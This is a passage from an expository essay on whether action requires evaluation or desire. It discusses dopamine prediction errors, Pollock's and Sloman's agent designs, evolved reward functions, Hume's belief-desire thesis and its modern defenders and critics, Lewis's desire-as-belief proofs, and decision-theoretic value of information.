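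Evidence for this account has grown since 1997. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that other laboratories have found similar signals with different tasks, species and recording methods. There is also causal evidence, which relies on an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, it learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues found that artificially stimulating rats' dopamine neurons was enough to restore learning in a blocking experiment. Other researchers found that inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a disappointing outcome.

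The simple version of the account faces several difficulties. Even in the original recordings, only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in the standard way. Later work found that dopamine neurons that connect to different regions differ in their genetic profiles and activity, and that many don't seem to signal prediction errors. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the prediction-error pattern is clearest in the neurons that project to the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. But in 2013 researchers found that dopamine release there rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be about zero. Some take this rise as a sign of value or motivation. Others have shown that a modified temporal-difference model can produce it if value climbs increasingly steeply near the goal.

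*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* raises a different problem. Dopamine in the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum fits an error that compares the outcome with a prediction from the stimulus alone, instead of with everything the animal has learned to expect. This would still be a prediction error, but only a partial one. It seems well established that some dopamine signals evaluate events against expectations, but not that dopamine broadcasts one error to the whole brain.

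Even a perfect match between dopamine and δ wouldn't show that every action needs an evaluation. In the model, the error mainly changes what the learner will do later. A monkey that has practised the jump a thousand times might keep jumping from habit for a while with no error signal, just as a program can still run the policy it has learned after an engineer switches off its learning.

### Pollock on how an agent evaluates the world

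In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock gives evaluation a larger role. On his account, an agent forms beliefs about its situation, evaluates the situation as it believes it to be, plans how to improve it, carries out the plans and starts again. He calls this cycle the doxastic-conative loop, "doxastic" meaning to do with belief and "conative" to do with striving. The agent uses values to select its goals and also to decide which plans to adopt, because a plan can achieve its goal and still be bad. For example, a friend might offer someone vanilla ice cream on condition that they eat a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle would get them the ice cream but take away much of the pleasure of eating it.

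In principle, an agent without goals could score every possible state of the world and steer toward the best. Pollock argues that no real agent could do this. If just 300 yes-or-no facts mattered, there would be 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Goals make the problem manageable by directing the search toward plans that have some chance of being worthwhile. This agrees with Wellman and Doyle's view of goals as an approximation.

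Pollock uses a similar argument about memory to work out what form evaluative information takes. If 150 yes-or-no features of a situation matter to a person, a stored preference ranking would need a place for each combination of them, which Pollock puts at 2³⁰⁰ or more. His total includes contradictory combinations, such as a dish that is both empty and full, but without these there are still about 10⁷¹, far too many for a brain to store. If the person instead stores a number for each simple state, about 300 entries are enough, because the value of a combination is normally the sum of the values of its parts. Exceptions get their own entries. Ice cream might be stored at 5 and a pickle at 1, with a separate entry of 2 for ice cream straight after a pickle.

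Adding values in this way requires more than an order of preference, but people can't introspect numbers for how much they like things. Pollock proposes that they represent how much they like something roughly as they represent lengths. Most people can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and they can also tell whether they like one thing a little or a lot more than another.

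Pollock then asks where the stored values come from. They can't all be built in, because an agent that values democracy needs the concept of democracy, which it has to learn. He argues that the agent can't infer them from its factual conclusions either, since nobody has plausibly explained how an agent could find out about objective goods. A philosopher who thinks that people can know moral facts would reject this step, and Pollock doesn't claim to have refuted that view.

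Pollock proposes that human values rest on "situation-liking", a feeling of being more or less satisfied with one's present situation. Hunger, pain and fatigue affect this feeling before a child has any relevant beliefs, and conditioning later extends it to things the child learns about. Desires and general likings then act somewhat like predictions of it. Pollock describes a woman who longs to travel abroad, does so for years and says she likes it, although she is bored on the planes and hates the food. Her desire is open to criticism because the trips don't make her like her situation. The feeling can also rest on a false belief. A machine that made someone falsely believe they had completed a great theory of physics would leave them very content, but Pollock thinks this is no reason to use it, because what counts is how much they would like the situation if they knew the truth about it.

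One of Pollock's examples bears on Hume's claim. He says he knows that he always enjoys skiing when he goes, but this knowledge doesn't make him want to go. He considers this irrational, but even if it is, he has a true belief about his own evaluations that doesn't motivate him. So a fact about what an agent would find good needs something else to turn it into a motive.

### Motives without rewards

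Pollock's loop derives goals from evaluation. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) argues that motives need not arise this way, and describes a design that produces motives and acts on them without reward at any stage.

A robot of this kind might watch a ball roll off a table. Its perceptual system constructs a description of what happened, which is factual information. Another mechanism stores a copy of the description among the robot's motives, where the same content specifies something to bring about. A planner works out how to get the ball back on the table and over the edge. The robot carries out the plan, and the motive is satisfied once the perceptual system registers that the ball has rolled off.

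Nothing in this sequence assigns a score to the falling ball. The robot doesn't predict that it will benefit or compare the fall with anything else it might do, and it receives no signal afterwards that makes it more likely to repeat the action. On Sloman's view, the motive exists because the robot has a mechanism that produces such motives, and there may be nothing more to say about what the robot gets out of it. A sneeze also happens because of a mechanism, but the robot has a motive that persists and can guide a new plan if the ball gets stuck behind a book.

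The robot design seems to refute the claim that action is impossible without reward, though a design on paper can't show that any animal works this way. It also shows what an agent would lose by having no evaluative information. The robot might copy a candle setting fire to a curtain as readily as a ball rolling off a table. If two plans would both work and one went through the flames, it would have no basis for preferring the other. Pollock's arguments explain what an agent needs to act well in a complicated world much better than they explain what it needs to act at all.

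### Whether selecting a motive is already an evaluation

One reply to Sloman is that the robot has to evaluate after all once it has two motives. If it has seen a ball fall and a door close, it can't copy both at once, and whatever decides between them ranks one above the other.

That depends on how the robot selects a motive. It might pick one at random or always take the newest. Taking the newest puts the motives in order, but their order of arrival needn't have anything to do with what is better or worse for the robot or its owner. If the robot instead put off every motive when its battery was low, its selection rule would track one of its needs, and we could reasonably say that the rule implicitly ranked staying charged above closing doors.

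A more determined critic could say that even a single motive ranks its fulfilment above its non-fulfilment. Wellman and Doyle consider such an interpretation, in which a goal is a utility function with just two levels. On this view, the robot prefers a world in which the ball falls. But if having a motive is enough to count as having an evaluation, then "action needs evaluation" means no more than "action needs a motive", which Sloman accepts. The same problem arises for attempts to infer preferences from behaviour. An observer can always assign a utility of 1 to whatever the robot did and 0 to everything else. The robot then maximises utility by definition, so assigning these utilities does not explain how it works.

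### Whether evolution did the evaluating

Another reply is that the evaluation may have taken place earlier, during evolution. An animal that copies what it sees may learn a great deal about balls and doors, and this may help it survive. If natural selection favoured the copying mechanism for that reason, the animal may have inherited the result of that evaluation.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) make this idea precise for agents that do have rewards. They distinguish a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life from outside, from the reward function that the agent learns from. They then search for the reward function that produces the fittest agents. In one experiment, simulated agents lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a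 thirsty agent couldn't eat.

Among 3,240 reward functions, many produced fitter agents than any function based on fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents didn't eat often enough. The best function scored being hungry and thirsty at −0.05 and being hungry but not thirsty at −0.01. It reflected a fact that held in every simulated world, that water helps an agent to eat, but each agent still had to learn where the water was.

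In another experiment, food was in closed boxes, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward function made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry agent than a closed one. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared. This would look like play to an observer, and it resembles what Sloman's robot does, but these agents open boxes because their reward function gives some states higher numbers than others.

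Results like these show that selection can build an evaluation into an agent, and that the evaluation need not closely resemble fitness. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) studied a similar process by simulating births and deaths. The agents evolved smaller rewards for movement when food was scarcer and occasionally moved, and the rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful. However, neither study shows that selection can build in only evaluations. Singh and colleagues searched over reward functions, but the same kind of search could be run over mechanisms that copy percepts into motives. The fittest of those mechanisms would contain no reward, even though it was chosen by ranking them by fitness.

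In a simulation like theirs, that ranking sits in the experimenters' program, where the agent can't use it. In nature, the ranking isn't stored anywhere. Animals with some mechanisms leave more descendants than animals with others, and a biologist can rank the mechanisms afterwards. Natural selection has no needs of its own and no sensors, so it isn't an information-user in Sloman's sense and can't supply evaluative information that the animal lacks. It explains why the animal has the mechanism, not what information the mechanism uses. *Re-biologizing RL* reaches a compatible conclusion by a different route, arguing that evolutionary ideas alone can't provide the formal account of agency that reinforcement learning is missing.

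An engineer can tell the two kinds of motivation apart in a machine. If half-open boxes earned the same reward as closed ones, the simulated agents should open boxes less and less as they relearned their values. Sloman's robot has no reward to change, and it would go on pushing balls off tables until someone disabled the copying mechanism or stopped the robot from seeing things fall. Nobody can cleanly make either change in an infant who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair, and the behaviour looks much the same on both accounts.

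## What Hume claimed, and the dispute over belief and desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason by itself can neither start nor stop an action. He concluded that reason and passion cannot fight for control of a person, and so rejected the still familiar view that virtue consists in reason winning that fight.

### The argument of the *Treatise*

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume sets out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He uses "passions" to mean all desires and aversions, including mild ones, as well as strong emotions.

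Hume begins by saying that reason can work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discover matters of fact, especially what causes what. Mathematics alone does not lead anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with a customer to learn what single payment would have the same effects as all the separate items together. The total influences what he does only because it bears on causes and effects.

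Knowledge of causes doesn't move anyone to act by itself either. When people expect pain or pleasure from something, they feel aversion or attraction to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they believe would cause or prevent it. A man with toothache comes to want a dentist's appointment because he believes a dentist can stop the pain. That belief explains why he wants an appointment in particular, but in Hume's words "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". If he cared nothing about his tooth, or about anything else a dentist could affect, the same causal knowledge wouldn't make him want to go.

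From this Hume infers that reason can't hold a passion back. Only a contrary impulse can oppose an impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also start an action when nothing opposed it. This is why he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", his best-known sentence. He thinks that when people say reason has overcome a passion, another passion has in fact overcome it. People mistake calm passions, such as kindness to children or the love of life, for reason because they cause so little disturbance. For example, a clerk may keep his temper with a rude customer because his calm desire to keep his job is stronger than his anger, which is a violent passion.

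In a separate argument, Hume claims that a passion is an "original existence" that doesn't represent anything, so it can't agree or disagree with the facts as a belief can. A man's anger no more refers to something else than his height does. Hume concludes that a passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Otherwise it isn't contrary to reason even to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

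The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept, because people are usually angry with someone about something, and a desire for figs is about figs. Sloman's restatement doesn't depend on this claim. He understands a motive as specifying something to do or achieve, so it has content. He keeps only the weaker point that a goal isn't true or false. That is enough to distinguish control information from factual information, but it doesn't show that factual information alone can't motivate anyone.

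In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, later in the *Treatise*, Hume uses his conclusion as a premise. He argues that moral judgments influence what people do and reason alone can't, so people don't arrive at moral judgments by reason alone. He calls reason "perfectly inert" here because it can't produce action unaided, but he gives it two ways of influencing conduct. It can reveal the existence of something that excites a passion, or it can find the means to satisfy a passion that a person already has. It can also end a passion, as when Hume longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious and stops longing for it once someone convinces him that he is wrong. On his account, then, a change in someone's beliefs can start, stop or redirect nearly anything the person does.

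Hume's remark that reason can excite a passion leaves a gap in his argument. If learning that there are figs nearby can give a person a new desire, an opponent may ask why the belief shouldn't count as the source of the action. Hume would answer that the belief only affects someone who is already disposed to be attracted by pleasure. He doesn't say clearly whether that disposition is itself a desire or just a fact about how human minds work, and much of the modern dispute is about this question. He also treats it as obvious that the prospect of pleasure attracts people. Pollock, who knew he would enjoy skiing and still didn't want to go, seems to be an exception, although his case supports the more general claim that a belief can fail to move someone.

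### Giving a reason and causing an action

The claim that facts alone do not produce action can be about reasons or about causes. A hiccup, for example, has a cause but is not done for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which a person actually does it. A man asleep in a burning house has a strong normative reason to leave, but no motivating reason until he wakes up.

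Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz distinguish the claim that beliefs alone give no reason to act from the claim that beliefs alone cause no action. They defend the causal claim, with an exception for reflexes. Hume's text has elements of both. He makes a causal claim when he says that reason never produces an action, but his remarks about what is contrary to reason concern whether anyone can criticise a passion as irrational. Someone could accept the causal claim and still hold that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is a terrible mistake.

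The exception for reflexes makes sense if the claim is about actions and not about every bodily movement. A puff of air makes a person blink whether or not they want to. David Lewis makes a similar point in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999), where he says that if an agent had no desires at all, whatever happened would be "entirely unmotivated". But the exception could be large. If most of an insect's behaviour is reflex, the claim covers little of it. The weaker claim that facts need some kind of control information still covers reflexes, because a reflex depends on a trigger.

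In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) says that intelligent thought and action require motivation and preferences, which he calls a truism that Hume noted and that needs no evidence. He was criticising researchers who say that intelligence requires emotion, and he thinks they often mean only that it requires motives. If a motive is whatever gets an agent to act, then action requires a motive by definition. The truism does not settle whether a belief could be a motive in this sense, which is what philosophers dispute.

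### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Michael Smith gives the most influential modern defence of the Humean view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He argues that every motivating reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Suppose a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening the window will let some in. She could hold the same belief and leave the window shut if she preferred the room stuffy.

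Smith argues in three steps that anyone who acts for a motivating reason has a desire, however dull or dutiful the action. First, anyone who acts for such a reason has a goal. Second, having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, rather than one that has to fit the world. Third, any state that the world has to fit is a desire.

Direction of fit is a metaphor, so Smith explains it by what beliefs and desires tend to do. If someone sees that a window is shut, a belief that it is open tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be open tends to remain and to dispose the person to open it. Both tendencies have exceptions, so the explanation also needs an account of what is normal. Without one, it can't classify the state of a conspiracy theorist who ignores the evidence as a stubborn belief rather than a strange desire.

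Smith's argument establishes less than it appears to. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal, Philip Pettit complains that Smith neither identifies the central issue nor settles it in the Humeans' favour. An anti-Humean can agree that everyone who acts has a goal, and that having a goal is a kind of desiring, but still hold that a belief was enough to produce the desire. Smith allows for this in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he says that a Humean need not deny that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires.

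The dispute matters especially to moral philosophers. Many want to say that moral judgments are beliefs, that moral judgments motivate by their nature, and that no belief motivates by its nature. These claims can't all be true, so anyone who holds the first two has a reason to look for beliefs that motivate by their nature.

### Desires that come from beliefs

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel divided desires into unmotivated ones, such as hunger, which come over a person, and motivated ones, which people arrive at by deliberating. For example, a woman who has just had lunch buys food on her way home because she knows she will be hungry by evening. She acts on a desire to buy it, but Nagel would say that she has this desire because she recognises a reason to buy food, and that the desire doesn't explain how she came to be motivated. An observer who calls it a desire may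 only be reporting that the reason moved her.

This doesn't refute Smith's conclusion, which is about what a motivating reason consists of, not where its parts come from. The woman has a goal, and Smith's conclusion requires no more than that. Whether the resulting view is still Humean is a separate question. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, points out that if reasoning could create desires without help from earlier ones, reason would look more like the master of the passions than their slave. He therefore adds a second thesis to Smith's, that reasoning can change what a person desires only if the person reasons partly from a desire. On this view, the woman reasons from a standing desire not to go hungry, which she has even after a large lunch.

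Critics have long complained that Humeans make their view too easy to defend by using "desire" for any state that can cause action, which lets them supply a hidden desire whenever someone acts. Sinhababu tries to avoid this objection by saying what else a desire does. It makes the thought of its object pleasant and the thought of missing it unpleasant, draws attention to things connected with its object, and grows stronger when the person sees or vividly imagines those things. Desire also comes in two forms: positive desire, which brings delight when satisfied, and aversion, which brings relief.

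An observer can look for these effects as well as the action itself. The philosopher Stephen Darwall describes a student, Roberta, who sees a film about the suffering of textile workers and joins a boycott. He supposes that she had no earlier desire to relieve suffering in general, so that learning the facts gave her a new motive. On Sinhababu's theory, she already had an aversion to people suffering, the film's images made it much stronger, and her dismay while watching is the displeasure that such an aversion should cause. An anti-Humean can reply that the dismay and the motive arose together when she understood what was happening. Her feelings during the film fit both accounts, so it would help to know whether other people's suffering had upset her before, when nobody had asked her to do anything about it.

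Sinhababu takes the point about vivid images from Hume, who illustrates it with a story from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states, and the Athenians chose Aristides, whom they trusted, to hear it for them. He reported that the plan was very advantageous and very unjust, and they voted against it. Hume doubts that the vote proves a great love of justice, because the Athenians had only a general idea of the advantage they were giving up. If they had been able to picture the burning fleet, they might have voted for the plan. If that is right, the way a fact is presented can affect how strongly it moves people, but it does so by acting on desires they already have.

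Sinhababu's account of desire also raises some doubt about Lewis's easier Humean reply. Lewis imagines a department choosing between two candidates, Neiss, an old friend and good company, and Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe the appointment would be good, all things considered, and you seem to do so against everything you want. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others are cold. You take no pleasure in the thought of hiring the best candidate, but you want to, and cold desires can move people too. On Sinhababu's theory, a desire with no pleasure attached would be unusual. He could say that you have an aversion to voting unfairly, which should bring some relief once you have done your duty. If you felt no relief, and wouldn't have been uneasy about voting for Neiss, that would count against his version of the theory.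 Lewis's version avoids this problem only because it gives an observer so little to check.

Sinhababu defends his theory only for human beings. He thinks agents who work differently are possible, so his defense doesn't support the claim that every conceivable agent, natural or artificial, needs desires. The belief-desire view is also less widely accepted among philosophers than its influence suggests. A reviewer of Sinhababu's later book, *Humean Nature*, wrote in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that the view stopped being the standard theory long ago.

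### The virtuous person and besires

John McDowell offered a different kind of counterexample in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argued that kindness is partly a way of seeing a situation, not a neutral view of the facts combined with a separate wish to be kind. In an earlier paper he imagined someone saying, "You don't know what it means that someone is shy and sensitive." The speaker assumes that anyone who fully understood would already be inclined to behave gently. McDowell also thought that for a virtuous person, other considerations, such as the awkwardness of leaving a party to look after a shy guest, no longer count as reasons at all, rather than just being outweighed.

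One objection is that two people could both see that the guest is shy and only one of them care. McDowell would deny that they see the same thing, because the indifferent person's grasp of the situation is clouded. He may be right, but his reply has the same fault as supplying a hidden desire for every action. If being unmoved is the only evidence that a person has missed something, nobody could find a case of full understanding without motivation. The indifferent person might describe the guest's feelings and predict what would upset him as well as the person who cares, and some manipulative people seem to be very good at this.

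*Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (Sinhababu, 2016) argues that a Humean view describes moral deliberation better than McDowell's does. Desire's effect on attention offers a natural explanation of silencing. A parent pulling a child out of a river doesn't weigh the damage to a coat, perhaps because a very strong desire for the child's safety keeps the coat from coming to mind. The same effect would explain why kind people notice shyness, because their desire comes before the perception and guides it.

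Some philosophers accept that motivation requires something desire-like but deny that it has to be a state separate from belief. J. E. J. Altham coined "besire" for a single state that is both a belief and a desire. If the belief that one ought to visit a sick friend were a besire, having it would include being motivated to go.

Smith's account of direction of fit rules out only besires that combine a belief and a desire with the same content. When someone perceives that the friend has had no visitor, a belief that the friend has had one should tend to disappear, while a desire that the friend should have one should tend to remain, and one state can't do both. But a besire would normally have two contents, because it would be a belief that visiting the friend is right and a desire to visit the friend. Learning that nobody has visited is no evidence that visiting isn't right. Edwards argues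 for this reason, in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, that critics need to say which type of besire they are rejecting.

How one explains direction of fit also matters. *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts Smith's causal account with normative accounts, which concern the proper aims of each kind of state or reasoning. It is easy to see how one state might be subject to two standards. For example, the belief that one ought to visit would be mistaken if visiting weren't right, and unfulfilled if one didn't visit.

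Depression is a harder case for besires. A severely depressed woman may believe as firmly as ever that she ought to ring her mother, yet feel no inclination to do it. If the belief remains when the motivation has gone, they look like two states. A defender of besires can say that the woman has lost the besire and now has an ordinary belief that she expresses in the same words. To be convincing, this reply would need some sign that the belief had changed, for example that the woman now gives it up more readily in an argument. Without such a sign, the Humean description is simpler.

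### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis used mathematics to try to refute one anti-Humean view, that rational people desire things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. He thought it made no difference whether one spoke of desires necessarily connected to beliefs or of states that are both belief and desire ("besires"), so his argument, if it works, also applies to some besires.

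Let C(A) be a person's credence in a proposition A, meaning how strongly the person believes it, on a scale from 0 to 1. C(A | B) is the credence in A on the supposition that B is true. V(A) is how much the person desires A to be true, which Lewis also puts on a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that A would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that

V(A) = C(Å)

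for every proposition A, and that this remains so however a rational person's credences change in response to evidence.

Decision theory already has a rule for V(A). In the version that Lewis used, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, V(A) is an average over the different ways in which A could be true:

V(A) = Σ C(Sᵢ | A) V(A and Sᵢ)

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true.

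An example with invented numbers shows how the two equations conflict. Let A be the proposition that the department appoints Meane, and suppose there is an even chance that the university will fund a new research centre. The appointment would have a value of 0.9 with the centre and 0.4 without it. It would also be a sign that the money is coming, because the department could hardly afford Meane otherwise. Suppose the chance of funding, given that Meane is appointed, is 0.8. By Jeffrey's rule, V(A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

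If you now learn that the university will fund the centre, V(A) rises to 0.9, and the desire-as-belief thesis requires your credence in Å to be 0.9 as well. If you learn that it won't, both must be 0.4. By the standard Bayesian rule, your credence in something after learning evidence should equal your earlier credence in it on the supposition that the evidence is true. So before the news, C(Å) must be 0.9 on the supposition of funding and 0.4 on the supposition of no funding. With the two outcomes equally likely, C(Å) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. But V(A) is 0.8 before the news, so the thesis must fail then if it is to hold after either piece of news.

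The mismatch arises because Jeffrey's rule uses the odds of funding given that Meane gets the job, while your present belief that the appointment would be good depends on the current odds of funding. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe Lewis's original proof more generally. As evidence changes a person's credences, C(Å) follows a linear function and V(A) follows a ratio of two linear functions, so the two can't stay equal except in trivial cases.

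Lewis published a simpler proof in 1996. It assumes that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is, an assumption that Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, call Invariance. If the desire-as-belief thesis holds both before and after you learn A, then

C(Å) = V(A) = C(Å | A)

so whether A would be good must be independent of whether A is true. But ordinary evidence can destroy this independence. Suppose the department has chosen but not announced its choice. Your credence that it has appointed Meane is 0.5, your credence that this would be good is 0.6, and you take the two to be independent. A reliable colleague then remarks, "If they haven't appointed Meane, they've made a mistake." Taken strictly, this rules out just one possibility, that Meane has not got the job and that appointing Meane would not have been good. That possibility had a credence of 0.2.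 Spreading it over the others in proportion raises C(Å) from 0.6 to 0.75. C(Å | A) stays at 0.6, because the remark says nothing about the cases in which Meane did get the job.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson object to Invariance. On the usual reading of Jeffrey's theory, V measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and something you are already certain of is not news. As you become more confident that Meane has the job, the value of hearing it gets closer to the value of hearing a tautology, such as that Meane either has the job or hasn't. So learning A generally changes V(A), contrary to Lewis's assumption. Rejecting Invariance doesn't rescue the simple thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson give another argument, which doesn't rely on Invariance, against every version on which things are either good or not good, with no degrees in between.

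Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied by changing the equation. Huw Price suggested that a desire for A should match the belief that A would be good on the supposition that A is true:

V(A) = C(Å | A)

This handles the colleague's remark, because both sides stay at 0.6. It also handles the research centre, because supposing that Meane gets the job changes the odds of funding on both sides. The new equation seems at least as faithful to what anti-Humeans had in mind as the old one, since someone deciding how much to want an appointment wants to know how good things would be if it happened. Campbell (2017) says in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that most critics have similarly accepted Lewis's argument as sound and tried to show that its consequences are less severe than they look. Campbell thinks the argument depends on a false assumption.

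John Broome made a related proposal that allows for degrees of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), he argued that a rational person desires something to a degree equal to its expected goodness, and that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept this. Expected goodness is the kind of average that Jeffrey's rule produces, so the proposal does not obviously conflict with decision theory. However, *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* derives a result like Lewis's against the proposal, given three further conditions that its author considers reasonable. Bradley and Stefánsson find the proposal consistent as long as propositions about value don't have fixed contents.

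Hájek and Pettit had already avoided Lewis's proofs by letting the content of "A is good" vary. In the proofs, Å is one fixed proposition for every person and every state of belief. If the meaning of "A is good" depends on the thinker's state of mind, Å can change as credences change, and the two sides of the equation need not become unequal. They note that several established theories of ethics have this feature. On a simple form of subjectivism, for example, when you say "Meane's appointment would be good", you mean that you approve of the appointment.

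Lewis anticipated this escape and thought it too easy, since for nearly any desire one can find some proposition that the person believes to the same degree. Hájek and Pettit reply that the escape works even if it is easy. In the subjectivist case, though, it is hard to see how it helps the anti-Humean. If believing that something is good means believing that one approves of it, the belief will naturally follow one's desires, as a thermometer reading follows a fever, and Hume could accept that. There is also an old worry that two people who disagree about Meane would not be contradicting each other, because each would be describing their own mind.

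Their proposal about "right" is more useful to the anti-Humean. On many views, the right option for a person is the one that would produce the most good given what that person believes about the consequences. Which option is right then depends partly on the person's credences, so Å again varies, but what is good need not depend on what anyone wants. A doctor who believes that a drug is right, in this sense, for her patient has a belief about more than her own attitudes. If rationality requires her to want to prescribe it to the same degree that she believes this, then one kind of belief constrains desire, and Lewis's proofs don't rule this out.

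A constraint on rational people still isn't a cause of their desires. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that the desire-as-belief thesis concerns what rationality requires, since ordinary people plainly fail to want some of the things they believe to be good. A Humean like Smith could therefore accept the thesis, and its failure wouldn't show that beliefs about the good never produce desires. For example, a programmer could write an agent that adds "bring about A" to its list of motives whenever its credence that A would be good passes 0.7. The agent would constantly violate Lewis's equation, because its motives would be either on or off, but its beliefs about the good would reliably produce motives because of the programmer's rule. Without the rule, the agent could have the same credences and never form a motive.

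## Why a store of facts selects no action

Decision theory gives a reason to doubt that facts of any kind could select an action by themselves. No matter how many facts an agent has, they don't determine which of its actions is best.

Suppose a monkey comes to a fork in its path at dusk. If it goes left, it will find food with a probability of 0.8 and shelter with a probability of 0.1. If it goes right, the probabilities are 0.3 for food and 0.9 for shelter. Let f and s be the utilities of food and shelter, with going without counted as 0. If the two utilities simply add up, the expected utilities (EU) of the paths are

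EU(left) = 0.8f + 0.1s

EU(right) = 0.3f + 0.9s

| Utility of food (f) | Utility of shelter (s) | EU(left) | EU(right) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Left |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Right |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

For a monkey that wants both food and shelter, the same probabilities make left better if food is worth more than 1.6 times as much as shelter, and right better if food is worth less than that.

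The point doesn't depend on these numbers. For any set of outcomes o with utilities u(o), the difference between the two paths is

EU(left) − EU(right) = Σ [p(o | left) − p(o | right)] u(o)

Reversing the sign of every utility reverses the sign of the difference in expected utility between the left and right paths. So if left is better for one agent, right is better for another with the same facts and the opposite tastes. Learning more changes the probabilities, but the reversal holds whatever the probabilities are. If every outcome has the same utility, the difference is zero, because the probabilities for each path add up to 1.

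This shows that facts alone don't make one action better than another, but not that they can't make one happen. An engineer could build a robot that always takes the path whose results are easiest to predict. If food and shelter are independent of each other, the entropy of the results is about 1.19 bits on the left and 1.35 bits on the right, so the robot would go left without assigning any utility to food or shelter. But a second robot with the same figures could take the less predictable path and go right. The two robots differ in their selection rule, which is control information. A habit of turning left could likewise select the path for an indifferent monkey.

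Choosing well also requires facts about what causes what. Pearl's *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) takes "You ought to do A if C" to mean that, if you know C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. On his account, working this out requires beliefs about what is likely, causal knowledge, and a ranking of possible situations by utility. Causal knowledge is needed because causing something differs from observing it. In a drought, finding the ground wet is good news because it suggests rain, but watering the ground yourself does not make rain more likely.

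Pearl's example is "If it is cloudy you ought to take an umbrella." He assumes that rain would be surprising on a clear day but not on a cloudy one, and that being caught in the rain without an umbrella is very bad, while every other outcome is bearable. The advice follows from these assumptions. If getting wet were as bearable as staying dry, the same beliefs about clouds and rain would support no advice.

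### When information is worth nothing

Decision theory can also put a figure on what a fact is worth. Suppose the monkey might get a signal before it chooses, such as a smell on the wind. The value of information (VOI) is

VOI = E[max EU(a | signal)] − max EU(a)

where each maximum is over the available actions a. The first term is the expected utility of the best action once the signal has arrived, averaged over the signals that might arrive. The second is the best the monkey can do without a signal.

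Suppose food is on only one side of the fork, equally likely to be left or right, and is worth 1 to the monkey. With no signal, either path has an expected utility of 0.5. With a perfect signal, the monkey always finds the food, so the signal is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A signal that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

A graph makes it easier to see when the value is zero. The philosopher Frank Ramsey drew one in an unpublished note from the 1920s, which Skyrms reproduces in *The Value of Knowledge*. It plots the expected utility of the best action against the probability of some fact. If the fact is that the food is on the left, the monkey's graph is a V, with a height of 0.5 in the middle and 1 at each end. The 80 per cent signal changes the monkey's probability from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The height is 0.8 at both points, so the monkey's expected utility rises by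 0.3 either way.

The signal has no value if every outcome has the same utility, because the graph is then flat and no signal can move the monkey to a higher point. It also has no value if a fallen tree blocks the right-hand path, so that the monkey can only go left. The graph is then a straight slope, and the signal moves the monkey up to 0.8 or down to 0.2 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5.

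Information is useless to an agent for a given decision if its value for that decision is zero. An agent with constant utility values all outcomes equally, so every fact is useless to it for every decision.

Information can also be useless to an agent that has preferences. Suppose the monkey is already 90 per cent sure that the food is on the left. If the 80 per cent signal points right, its confidence in the left falls to about 69 per cent, and it should still go left. The signal carries about 0.1 bits of Shannon information but has no value. The number of bits also does not depend on the stakes. If the food were worth 10 instead of 1, a perfect signal in the original example would be worth 5, but it would still carry one bit.

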